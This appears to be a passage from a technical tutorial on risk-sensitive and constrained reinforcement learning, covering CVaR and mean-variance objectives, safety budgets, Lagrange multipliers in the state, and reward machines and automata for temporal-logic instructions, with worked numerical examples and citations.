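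Suppose the grid points are a distance d apart and, for every target, the agent's policy has an expected shortfall within δ of the smallest possible. Then the grid point just below the best target has a score within d + δ/τ of the optimum. The designer picks the grid point with the highest score, and the CVaR of the resulting policy is at least that score, so it is also within d + δ/τ of the optimum.

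Ávila Pires and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind for policies found by dynamic programming over return distributions. They state that a grid spacing of ε and an inner error of ε lead to a loss of at most 4ε, but their proof leaves out the division by τ. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.1. The gamble's average shortfall below any target is at most 1 more than the sure option's, so always gambling has an inner error of 1. But the gamble's CVaR is −10 and the sure option's is 0, so the loss is 10, while the stated bound with ε = 1 is 4. The bound holds if the inner error is at most τε.

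The correction matters most for rare disasters. If the designer cares about the worst 1% of runs, an error in the expected shortfall can produce an error a hundred times as large in CVaR.

### Why one target doesn't give a reward for CVaR

Each target comes with an ordinary reward on the augmented states. The reward for the best target could be called "the reward for CVaR" in the sense that any policy optimal for it also maximises CVaR. Such a policy's score equals the highest achievable CVaR, and its own CVaR can't be lower than its score.

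The reward still ranks other policies wrongly. In the two-step example with g = 12, the reward gives a score of 4 to the policy that always takes the sure 4 and a score of 3 to the policy that gambles only after 10, although both have a CVaR of 4. A different target or a larger memory can't fix this in general, because no reward can rank the three policies at the start of this section as CVaR does.

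So this succeeds only in the second of the three senses from the first section. The designer also doesn't know which reward to use until the outer search finishes.

### From portfolios to decision processes

The same idea has a longer history for variance. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed, using a single-period model, that investors should weigh the mean of their return against its variance. Ordinary dynamic programming fails when there are several periods because the variance is not a sum of contributions from each step.

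Duan Li and Wan-Lung Ng solved the portfolio problem with several periods in 2000, using what they called an embedding method. They placed the problem in a family of easier ones, each with a quadratic utility of final wealth. In terms of a target, the connection is

E[G] − λVar(G) = max over g of E[G − λ(G − g)²],

where λ sets how much the investor dislikes variance. Expanding the square gives (1 + 2λg)G − λG² − λg², so for a fixed g the investor only has to maximise a weighted combination of the averages of G and G².

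Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, extend this approach to general decision processes with runs of fixed length and no discounting. They call g the "pseudo mean". Their memory variable starts at g and goes down by each reward received. The agent collects its rewards as usual and pays a penalty of λ times the square of whatever is left at the end. For every g this is an ordinary augmented MDP. (With discounting, the mix of a linear and a quadratic term fails the condition on f from the previous section, so the agent would also need to store the weight γᵗ.)

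For portfolios, Xia and Yu recover exactly Li and Ng's solution. The investor's wealth already reflects all past gains, so the memory variable is unnecessary. At each step, the amount invested in risky assets is proportional to the gap between g + 1/(2λ) and the final wealth that safe interest alone would produce. The investor therefore takes less risk as this projected wealth approaches g + 1/(2λ). If it exceeds that level, the investor reverses the risky positions and accepts a lower expected return to bring wealth back down. This is a drawback of using variance, which counts unexpectedly high returns as risk.

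### An algorithm that can stop too early

Solving the inner problem for every possible g is slow, so Xia and Yu alternate between updating g and updating the policy. They start with some policy, set g to its mean return, find the best policy for that g, and repeat until nothing changes. No step lowers the objective, because each one maximises the same expression over either the policy or g. They prove that the algorithm ends at a local optimum, but a better policy may exist.

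With λ = 0.105, the two-step example shows how this happens. Always taking the sure 4 gives a mean of 9 and a variance of 25, so the objective is 6.375. Gambling only after 0 gives a mean of 10 and a variance of 34, which raises the objective to its optimum of 6.43.

The algorithm's answer depends on its starting policy. If it starts with the policy that always takes the sure 4, it sets g = 9. After a first reward of 0, the sure 4 has a value of 4 − 0.105 × 25 = 1.375, while the gamble averages 1.275. The sure 4 is also better after 10, so the policy doesn't change and the algorithm stops at 6.375. If it starts with the policy that always gambles, it sets g = 11. The best response to that target is to gamble only after 0, and the next round doesn't change this policy.

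Xia and Yu also prove that their algorithm finds the global optimum when states and actions vary continuously over convex sets and both the next state and the reward are linear in the state and the action. Portfolio selection meets these conditions. In a test with four periods, an initial wealth of 1 and λ = 2, the algorithm reached the same target, about 10.1, from five different starting guesses.

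Xia and Yu tested the algorithm on an inventory problem that doesn't meet these conditions. A manager with room for ten units orders stock over ten periods while demand varies at random. They compared the algorithm with a grid search over targets from −300 to 400 in steps of 0.1. When the manager started with at most four units in stock, the algorithm found the global optimum from all five starting guesses they tried. With five or more units, some guesses led to a different local optimum. The local optima had very similar values, so stopping at one that wasn't global made little difference in this problem, though it might in others.

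A variance problem can require a search for a target without requiring memory of past rewards. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) considers how much the reward at a single step varies in the long run, instead of how much the total varies between runs. For a fixed target g, the squared distance (r − g)² depends only on the current reward, so the inner problem is an MDP on the original states, with no stock. The outer search remains because the correct g is the long-run average reward, which depends on the policy. Xia and Ma find the global optimum by repeatedly discarding groups of policies that they can prove are no better than one already found.

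The embedding method is still used for portfolios. *Dynamic Factor Model-Based Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Portfolio Constraints* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to investors who cannot sell short or can hold only a few assets at a time, in markets where observable factors help predict returns. The solution is a precommitted policy, which the investor chooses at the start and sticks to. As in the CVaR example, this policy is time-inconsistent, but it is the best one for the whole period.

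### Other measures with a target

CVaR and the mean-variance trade-off both belong to a larger family, the optimised certainty equivalents. They have the form

max over g of { g + E[u(G − g)] }

for some concave function u with u(0) = 0. One interpretation is that a person expects an uncertain income G and spends g of it in advance. The function u gives the value of what is left, or the pain of the debt if G turns out to be less than g.

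| u(x) | Resulting measure |
|---|---|
| min(x, 0)/τ | CVaR |
| x − λx² | mean minus λ times the variance |
| 1 − e⁻ˣ | −log E[e⁻ᴳ], which ranks policies by exponential utility |

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) organises its overview of the field around this family. For each g, the inner problem is to optimise an expected utility of the return, so the stock works as before. Wang and colleagues turned this reduction into learning algorithms for the whole family. The target is unnecessary in the exponential case, because changing g multiplies the exponential term by the same factor for every policy, so it never changes which policy is best.

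Spectral risk measures need more than one target. They average all outcomes, never giving a worse outcome less weight than a better one. One example is the average of two CVaRs, one for the worst half of outcomes and one for the worst quarter. In the two-step problem, this measure is 4 for always taking the sure 4 and 3 for gambling only after 0, so the extra weight on the worst quarter reverses their order.

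Each CVaR in the mixture has its own target. Once the designer fixes them all, the sum is again the expectation of one function of the return, with a kink at each target. Without discounting, a single stock is still enough because every term depends on the same total. The outer search is harder because a grid over two targets has the square of the number of points in a grid over one, and a measure that mixes many levels needs many targets. Moghimi and Ku (2025) developed a method for such measures. As Ávila Pires and colleagues describe it, the inner objective is a hinge averaged over a random target, and the agent improves its policy using the full distribution of returns.

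Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a general method for any cost measure that is a minimum, over one or more parameters θ, of the expectation of some function f_θ of the total cost. The agent tracks the cost so far, and for each θ, the telescoping reward from the previous section uses f_θ as its function.

Chávez and Li's main application is protection against wrong probabilities. The designer limits how far the true distribution of the total cost may be from the model's, and the agent minimises the highest expected cost within that limit, as if an adversary picked the distribution. Chávez and Li use a known duality result to replace the adversary's maximisation with a minimisation over two parameters. This minimisation and the agent's can be done in either order. If the limit uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,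 a common measure of the difference between two distributions, one parameter has an explicit solution. For each value of the other, the agent then optimises an exponential utility, which needs no stock when there is no discounting.

### When the best target is a minimum

The order of the two steps matters when the agent maximises but the formula minimises over the target. Ávila Pires and colleagues study such a case, which they call optimistic CVaR. It is the average return over the best fraction τ of outcomes:

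min over g of { g + E(G − g)₊/τ }.

This objective makes sense when failures do little harm and one excellent result is enough. An example is the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, where a researcher can throw away every poor solution.

The objective is now a maximum over policies of a minimum over targets. Swapping the maximum and minimum can raise the value but never lower it. The two orders give the same value here by a minimax argument, which works because the agent may randomise between policies. The expression is then linear in the policies' probabilities and convex in the target g. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove this equality and propose the same kind of grid search as for ordinary CVaR.

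However, the search can find the right value without finding a policy that achieves it. Suppose an agent acts once, with τ = ½. It can take a certain reward of 4 or a gamble that gives 6 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. The best half of outcomes averages 4 for the certain reward and 3 for the gamble. If the agent takes the gamble with probability ⅔, it gets 6 in one sixth of all runs and 4 in one third. These runs make up the best half and average 14/3, or about 4.67.

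The search over targets also gives 14/3, at g = 10/3. At that target the sure option and the gamble have the same score, so the inner problem doesn't determine how often to choose each. An agent that always chooses one action gets 4 or 3. To reach 14/3, it has to choose the probabilities so that 10/3 is also the minimising target for the mixture, which here means gambling two thirds of the time.

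## Can the agent carry a risk level or a safety budget instead?

The stock records what the agent has already earned. An agent could instead carry a number about the rest of the run, such as a risk level (the fraction of the remaining outcomes that counts as "the worst") or a safety budget (the cost it may still incur). The standard way of using a risk level for CVaR can choose the wrong policy. The risk level is appealing because it always lies between 0 and 1, while a stock can take any value, and because it seems to make the search for a target unnecessary. The safety budget works, but for a stricter kind of constraint than designers often want.

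### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

Imagine an adversary who wants to make the agent's average return as low as possible. The adversary can multiply the probability of each outcome by a weight ξ between 0 and 1/τ, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. The best strategy is to put the maximum weight on the worst outcomes until the probabilities reach 1. By then the adversary has covered exactly the worst fraction τ, so

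CVaR(G) = min over ξ of E[ξG], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/τ and E[ξ] = 1.

This is the dual form of CVaR. It agrees with the formula from the previous section, because for any target g and any permitted weights,

E[ξG] = g − E[ξ(g − G)] ≥ g − E(g − G)₊/τ.

The two sides are equal at the best target and the worst weights. In the earlier two-step example, the policy that always gambles returns 0, 10, 12 or 22 with equal probability. With τ = ½, the adversary gives weight 2 to the returns 0 and 10 and weight 0 to the others, so the weighted average is 5.

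*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that CVaR also measures robustness to errors in the model. The paper models these errors as an adversary that multiplies the transition probabilities by some factor at each step. The product of these factors along any run can't exceed 1/τ, so the adversary can't make the worst transition much more likely at every step.

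### A recursion over states and risk levels

The adversary can also reweight outcomes one step at a time. Suppose the current risk level is y and the next state is s' with probability p(s'). The adversary first chooses a weight ξ(s') for each next state, then reweights the runs that pass through it. No run can have a total weight above 1/y, so the remaining weight is at most 1/(yξ(s')). This is the limit for CVaR at the risk level y' = yξ(s'). For a fixed policy, therefore,

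CVaR_y(G) = min over ξ of Σ p(s') ξ(s') CVaR_y'(G | s').

The new risk level is the share of runs through s' that belong to the worst fraction y. In the two-step example, the best policy gambles only after a first reward of 0, and the worst half of its runs are exactly those that start with 0. The risk level therefore rises from ½ to 1 after a first reward of 0 and falls to 0 after a first reward of 10. At level 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, so the agent prefers the gamble, and at level 0 it is the worst case, so the agent prefers the sure 4. An agent that updates its risk level this way follows the best policy, whereas one that keeps τ = ½ throughout does not.

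Pflug and Pichler proved this decomposition for fixed policies. Chow and colleagues used it to choose policies by adding a maximum over actions. In terms of rewards, their recursion is

V(s, y) = maxₐ min over ξ of Σₛ' T(s' | s, a) ξ(s') [R(s, a, s') + γV(s', yξ(s'))].

The risk level y is continuous, so their algorithm computes V at a grid of levels and interpolates between them. They stated that V is the highest achievable CVaR and that a single calculation gives the best policy for every starting state and risk level. Other researchers built on the method, for example to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

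### The recursion can choose the wrong policy

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows with a one-step example that these optimality claims are false. The agent starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability, and τ = ½. In s2 it always receives 10. In s1 it can choose a safe action that gives a reward of 0 or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

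The adversary chooses only a risk level y for s1, which leaves 1 − y for s2. The table shows the reweighted average return for three values of y.

| Risk level y in s1 | Gamble | Safe action | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A policy's CVaR is the lowest value the adversary can force, which is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. The highest achievable CVaR is therefore 0. The recursion instead takes the lowest value in the last column, which is 4.

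The recursion puts the choices in the wrong order. It has the adversary pick a risk level first and the agent then pick the best action for it, but the agent actually commits to an action in s1, and that choice determines the worst half of its runs. The recursion therefore overstates the agent's value by letting it respond to an adversary that exists only in the calculation. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error occurs even when the risk level y is continuous.

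In this example the two actions tie at y = 0.6, so the agent may still pick the safe one. Hau and colleagues give another example, with three actions in s1, in which the agent picks a bad one. With τ = ½, the recursion gives a value of 100 but selects an action with a CVaR of 0. The best action has a CVaR of 50, and the recursion never selects it at any risk level. That action does reasonably well whatever the adversary does, but at each risk level one of the other two does at least as well. Hau and colleagues can make the loss arbitrarily large by changing one reward.

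Hau and colleagues suspect that researchers missed the problem because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar decomposition for entropic value-at-risk, which limits the adversary by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fails even for evaluation. They give a corrected version, but it also fails when the agent uses it to choose a policy. Methods that use a stock and a target are unaffected.

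### When the risk levels contradict the policy

The recursion can also overestimate the value of a policy that depends on the risk level. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) define the evaluation gap as the recursion's value for a policy minus the policy's true CVaR. They prove that this gap is never negative, so the recursion never underestimates a policy.

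They trace the gap to a conflict in the three-action example, where no risk level in s1 fits both the agent's action and its true worst outcomes. The policy from the recursion takes a1 in s1 if the risk level is above ½ and a2 otherwise. With τ = ½, the recursion keeps the risk level at ½ when the agent reaches s1, so the agent takes a2. But the correct risk level there is 1, because the worst half of this agent's runs are exactly the runs through s1. At level 1, the policy would have taken a1 and produced different runs.

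Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. Take a reweighting that gives the policy's true CVaR and try to assign a risk level to every partial history. The assignment is consistent if it meets three conditions:

- It starts at τ and ends, for each complete run, at τ times that run's weight.
- At each step, the average of the next risk levels equals the current one.
- At each assigned risk level, the policy chooses the action that the agent actually took.

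The evaluation gap is zero exactly when at least one worst-case reweighting has a consistent assignment. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the third condition, so the decomposition evaluates such policies correctly.

The same example rules out a policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best actions in s1 are a2, a3 and a1, respectively. Under each of these optimal policies, the agent arrives in s1 with a risk level of 0.5. A policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level would have to take three different actions for the same pair of inputs.

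Godbout and Durand therefore recommend searching for a policy one starting risk level at a time. They describe stock-based methods as limited in the same way, but a single policy on states and stocks can serve every τ, because τ affects only the choice of starting stock. The risk level still has the practical advantage of a fixed range. Godbout and Durand leave open whether, for a given starting level, every history-dependent policy has a counterpart without an evaluation gap.

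### Value-at-risk allows a valid recursion

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level τ is the highest number z such that the return falls below z with probability at most τ. It does not measure how bad the returns below z are.

For VaR, the risk level is a permitted probability of failure, and the agent decides how to divide it among the next states. Hau and colleagues prove that

VaR_τ(G) = max over y of minₛ' VaR_y(s')(G | s'), where Σ p(s') y(s') ≤ τ.

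The agent now chooses both the division and the actions to maximise value. Two maximisations can be done in either order without changing the result, so the problem with CVaR doesn't arise.

In the two-action example, let τ = 0.2. The agent can use its whole allowance in s1 by permitting a failure probability of 0.4 there and 0 in s2. Half the runs start in s1, so the overall failure probability is 0.2. The gamble returns 100 unless it fails, and s2 returns 10, so the agent gets at least 10 in 80% of runs. The safe action has a VaR of 0 because half its runs return 0.

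Hau and colleagues extend this recursion to any fixed number of steps, with a policy that depends on the state, the risk level and the time step. They also correct an earlier method by Xiaocheng Li and colleagues, who confused two definitions of a quantile that differ when a range of values qualifies as the quantile.

### A budget that no run may exceed

Suppose each step has a safety cost l, which is never negative, and the total cost of a run must not exceed d. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, put the remaining budget z into the state. It starts at d and changes by

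z' = (z − l)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. The division by γ serves the same purpose as it does for the stock.

The agent receives the usual reward while z ≥ 0 and a reward of −n at every step once z is negative. Because costs are never negative, z stays negative once the budget is overspent, so a run meets the limit exactly when z never falls below zero.

If the penalty for exceeding the safety budget is infinite, any chance of exceeding it makes the expected return −∞. A policy with a finite value must therefore stay within the budget with probability one, and the best of these policies is the one that earns the most reward. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, they all have value −∞ and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

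Learning algorithms need a finite penalty n for each penalised step. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the optimal values approach those of the problem with an infinite penalty. For any finite n, though, the agent may accept a small risk of overspending the budget. Suppose a safe route has a return of −10, while a shortcut has a return of −5 before penalties but overspends the budget in 1% of runs, with one penalised step in each. The shortcut's value is −5 − 0.01n, so the agent prefers it whenever n is below 500.

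Sootla and colleagues implemented the method as a wrapper around the environment, which let them combine it with several standard learning algorithms. On a pendulum swing-up task, their agents stayed within budget in every test run, while agents trained to limit the average cost sometimes exceeded the budget. In the more complex Safety Gym environment, their agents also exceeded it in a few runs. In another test, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, probably because such large values caused numerical problems.

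The budget in the state matters as well as the penalty. Removing it on a double-pendulum task made the agent too cautious and much worse at the task, since it couldn't observe how much budget remained. On the simpler pendulum task, removing it made little difference because all runs started in nearly the same position, so the time step was already a good guide to the remaining budget.

The budget also lets one agent work with different limits. Agents trained with random starting budgets between 5 and 100 could follow budgets of 40 and 80 without further training. The budget does not keep the agent safe while it is still learning, which Sootla and colleagues list as a limitation.

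### Why a limit on average cost is different

Many constraints limit the expected cost rather than the cost of every run. Suppose an agent acts once and can either work, for a reward and cost of 1, or rest, for a reward and cost of 0. If the expected cost may be at most ½, the best policy is to work with probability ½. A safety budget of ½ would rule out work altogether, while a budget of 1 would allow it every time.

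A single run can't show whether the agent meets this limit, because a run with a cost of 1 could come from the coin-flipping policy, which meets it, or from a policy that always works, which doesn't. In the double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that agents with a limit on average cost met it by favouring safety from some starting positions and performance from others, so some runs were far over the limit.

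Jiang and colleagues, in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and add the accumulated cost to the state. This handles limits on the expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a threshold, and on CVaR. The probability and CVaR limits are possible because the agent tracks the accumulated cost. If a fixed penalty applies when the total first passes a threshold, its expected value is proportional to the probability of passing it. A penalty for each unit above the threshold measures how far the total exceeds it on average, which is a term in the formula for CVaR.

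Jiang and colleagues tested the record and the penalty separately. In a grid world, the agent needed both to perform well while staying within the limit. In a highway-driving task, an agent with only the record learned to drive safely but was overcautious, and adding the penalty corrected this.

A fixed penalty still can't single out the coin flip. If the penalty for work is below 1, the agent always works, and if it is above 1, the agent always rests. At exactly 1, all policies have the same value, including the one that always works and breaks the limit. (A later section shows why a constrained ranking of policies is not a reward in general.)

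### Letting the penalty change as the agent acts

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also shows that for some constrained problems, no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. The paper's solution is to add the weight to the state. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty per unit of the constrained quantity. It rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it.

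Suppose the choice between work and rest repeats indefinitely. After each step, the multiplier changes to

λ' = max(0, λ + 0.2 × (cost − ½)),

and the agent takes the action with the higher value of reward − λ × cost. If λ starts at 0.95, the agent works, which raises λ to 1.05. It then rests, which lowers λ to 0.95 again. It continues to alternate, and its average cost is exactly ½.

Each fixed λ gives an ordinary reward, so the multiplier defines a family of problems, as the target did for CVaR. Here, though, the agent moves between the problems while it acts instead of choosing one at the start. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy. The procedure relies on memory that persists from one decision to the next. If each run has only one decision and λ resets each time, the agent makes the same choice in every run.

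### A fixed reward with a bounded penalty

A changing multiplier makes learning harder to analyse, because every change in λ alters the reward and therefore the values that the agent has estimated. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this by recording the accumulated excess cost instead. (A CMDP is an MDP with constraints.) Their memory z starts at 0 and changes by

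z' = z + cost − limit,

so it can become negative when the agent stays below the limit. The reward on the augmented states is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z'),

where Φ is a Huber function: zero for z ≤ 0, Lz²/(2W) for z between 0 and W, and L(z − W/2) above W. These terms telescope, so the sum of the new rewards over T steps is the total original reward minus Φ of the final excess.

The slope of Φ works like a multiplier. It is zero while the agent has no excess cost, rises steadily as the excess grows, and never exceeds L. The rewards therefore stay bounded, whereas the ideal version of Sauté RL needs an infinite penalty. However, with a bounded penalty the agent may exceed the limit slightly.

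In the example of work and rest, take T = 10,000 steps. Yu and colleagues set W to √T, which is 100, and L to 2 divided by the margin by which some policy can stay below the limit. Resting leaves a margin of ½, so L = 4. The agent gains from more work until the slope 4z/100 reaches 1, which happens at an excess of z = 25. It therefore works in 5,025 steps instead of 5,000, and its average cost is 0.5025. As T increases, the total excess grows as √T/4, but the average excess per step shrinks towards zero.

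Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that must learn the transition probabilities as it acts. They measure its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best stationary policy that meets the limit, and its total violation of the limit. With high probability, both grow no faster than √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The best earlier guarantee for a computationally efficient algorithm in this setting was T^(2/3). For a million steps, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is 10,000 and the new one is 1,000.

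The smaller memory update also makes learning easier, because the agent knows exactly how z will change and only has to learn the transitions between the original states.

The theorem covers finite environments where the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. The agent must know in advance the rewards, the costs, the margin and how much its starting state can affect the long-run totals under the optimal policy. Under these assumptions, the bound includes every violation the agent commits while learning.

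## How does an automaton turn a temporal instruction into a reward?

Many instructions are about the order of events, such as "bring coffee once someone has asked for it". To follow them, the agent only needs to remember which stage of the task it has reached, rather than a number such as a stock, budget or multiplier.

In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove showed how a program can construct this memory automatically. The designer writes a formula about the past in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "previously" and "since", and the agent earns a reward whenever the formula is true. The program then adds the truth values of the formula's parts to the state. These values are enough because the truth of such a formula depends only on what is happening now and on which of its parts were true one step ago. For example, the program needs only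 one bit to track "someone has asked for coffee and none has arrived since", which is true now if a request arrives now, or if it was true one step ago and no coffee arrives now.

### Reward machines and the product

Designers can also specify the memory directly, as a reward machine. This is a finite automaton with a set U of memory states, a starting state u₀ and two rules, one for the next memory state and one for the reward. Both rules depend on the current memory state and on what has just happened. In *Reward Machines*, the agent can detect certain events, so the designer can write the rules in terms of "request" and "coffee" instead of listing the environment states where these occur.

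Suppose a robot with a pot of coffee moves around a grid of 25 cells. It receives a request whenever it enters the front-desk cell, and it delivers coffee whenever it enters the office cell. The designer wants to pay 1 for each delivery that follows a request. If a Markov reward pays 1 for every entry into the office, the robot steps in and out of the office forever and never returns to the desk. A reward machine with two memory states solves the problem:

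| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | request | waiting | 0 |
| idle | coffee delivered | idle | 0 |
| waiting | request | waiting | 0 |
| waiting | coffee delivered | idle | 1 |

If neither event happens, the memory state stays the same and the reward is 0.

The product of the environment and the machine is an augmented MDP whose states are the pairs (s, u). Here it has 25 × 2 = 50 states. Entering the office gives a reward of 1 when the machine state is "waiting" and 0 when it is "idle", so the reward is now Markov because it depends only on the current pair and the action. From the same cell, the robot can now head towards the desk when the machine state is "idle" and towards the office when it is "waiting".

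Each policy on the product has the same value as the corresponding policy with memory in the original environment, and the agent can learn in the product without knowing the transition probabilities (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*). A program lets the environment take its step and then updates the automaton's state u.

### Instructions about finite runs

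Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a common language for such instructions. Computer scientists first used it in the 1970s to specify how systems should behave. Its formulas combine statements about single steps with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | a is true eventually |
| G a | a is always true |
| a U b | a stays true until b becomes true, and b does become true |

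Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three standard control problems into LTL. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up. With the operators in the opposite order, G F a means that a happens infinitely often.

If every run ends, "always" means "until the end of the run". A program can then translate any LTL formula into a finite automaton that finishes in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. The designer gives a reward of 1 at the end of an accepted run and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a policy's value is the probability that it follows the instruction, so the reward ranks all policies correctly.

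Finite automata capture exactly the regular properties of finite runs. By the first section's rule, two histories can share a memory value if the objective treats every continuation of them alike. A property is regular when this rule sorts all possible histories into a finite number of groups, and the smallest automaton has one state for each group. Regular properties include sequences, loops and conditions, as well as a few properties that LTL can't express, such as "visit the office an even number of times", which needs only two memory states. "Make as many deliveries as there were requests" isn't regular, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. The next section covers such objectives.

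### Instructions about runs that never end

An infinite run has no final state in which to check the automaton, so designers usually use Büchi acceptance instead. They mark some of the automaton's transitions as accepting, and a run succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

Suppose an agent has to keep visiting two places, s and g. The automaton has two memory states, "looking for s" and "looking for g". Reaching s moves it to "looking for g", and reaching g moves it back. If the move back is the accepting transition, a run succeeds exactly when it completes infinitely many rounds.

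"Eventually stay up forever" is harder because no finite history shows whether the pendulum will fall again. A deterministic Büchi automaton, in which each event leads to just one next state, would have to recognise the last fall. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can move to a second state, which stands for "no more falls", without confirmation that the last fall has happened. It then takes an accepting transition at every step, but the run fails if the pendulum falls again.

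In the product, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent. Some automata need guesses that depend on future random events, which the agent can't foresee. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use limit-deterministic automata, in which all guessing happens before the first accepting transition. A suitable automaton of this kind lets the agent guess as well as it could if it knew the future. In the pendulum example, the agent can wait until it is able to keep the pendulum up. Researchers now call automata with this property "good for MDPs", and recent work, including *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), still relies on them. These automata can express every ω-regular property, including all of LTL.

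An earlier method by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used deterministic Rabin automata, which list several ways to succeed. Each way requires some transitions to happen infinitely often and others to eventually stop. The agent needed a separate reward for each way. Hahn and colleagues use a grid to show the problem. The agent may settle in either of two good cells but must never enter a bad one. A move from the start leads to one of the good cells at random, so the agent can always succeed by staying where it lands. But a reward for only one of the good cells gives the agent a reason to leave the other. If the two directions are equally likely, an agent that follows this reward ends up in the bad cell in a third of its runs.

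### Why not pay for every accepting transition?

The seemingly natural reward for a Büchi automaton, 1 for each accepting transition, depends on how often these transitions happen, whereas the instruction only requires that they never stop happening. Hahn and colleagues point out that a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that takes them at every step in half its runs and never in the rest. But the first policy's average reward per step is only 0.1, while the second's is 0.5.

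Hahn and colleagues solve this by ending the run at random. At each accepting transition, the run moves to a final state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and the agent tries to reach that state. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions eventually reaches it, however rarely it takes them. The two policies above reach it with probabilities 1 and ½, so this objective ranks them correctly.

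This can go wrong when a run takes some accepting transitions and then fails. Suppose one policy always takes 20 accepting transitions before failing, while another succeeds in half its runs and takes none in the others. The first policy reaches the final state with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9, so the agent prefers the policy that always fails. For ζ = 0.99 the probability is 0.18, and the agent correctly prefers the second policy.

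Hahn and colleagues prove that in any finite environment a large enough ζ makes every optimal policy for the new problem optimal for the original instruction. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) × f < δ,

where f is the largest average number of accepting transitions that any policy takes before its long-run behaviour is settled, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best. In the example, f = 20 and δ = ½, so any ζ above 0.975 works. The designer usually can't calculate this threshold, because f and δ depend on the unknown transition probabilities. If some policy succeeds with certainty, every ζ below 1 works in theory.

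In their experiments, a standard learning algorithm found the correct success probability on all 21 test problems, the largest of which had 122 environment states. One problem offered a choice between a path that succeeds with certainty and a path that has many accepting transitions but ends in failure. In theory any ζ should work for this problem, but with a low ζ the algorithm couldn't distinguish the two paths, because both led to the final state almost every time.

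### Discounting can still choose wrongly

Reaching the final state is an undiscounted objective, but most learning algorithms discount rewards. If the agent earns 1 for reaching that state, success at step k is worth only γᵏ.

Suppose one policy is sure to succeed at step 20 and another succeeds at step 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise never.

| Discount factor | Sure success at step 20 | 90% success at step 1 |
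|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

With γ = 0.99 the agent picks the less reliable policy. More memory can't correct this, because the product already contains all the task information the agent needs. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects it in this environment, but not in general. Suppose the reliable policy instead reaches the goal with probability p at each step. It still reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, but for p = 0.001 its value at γ = 0.999 is only about 0.50. To rank the policies correctly, the designer needs 1 − γ to be less than about p/9, but p is a transition probability that the agent has yet to learn.

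Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem. They describe a set of states and actions where, for any reward machine and any discount factor below 1, there are transition probabilities under which a policy with the highest discounted reward doesn't have the highest chance of reaching the goal.

Their proof uses a choice like the one above. A quick route either reaches the goal immediately or hits a dead end, while a slow route leads to a waiting state. Suppose first that the quick route always works and the waiting state has no exit. The reward must then favour the quick route by some margin. Now suppose the waiting state has a tiny chance of leading to the goal at each step. The slow route is then certain to reach the goal eventually, but a run that takes it will probably stay in the waiting state for a very long time, and discounting makes later rewards count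 for almost nothing. The reward therefore still favours the quick route, even when that route's chance of success drops slightly below 1.

The theorem holds even if the reward depends on the whole history, as long as rewards are bounded. Without that condition, the designer could give a reward of γ⁻ᵏ for reaching the goal at step k, which cancels the discount. But this reward grows without limit as k increases, and the agent has to keep track of k to predict it.

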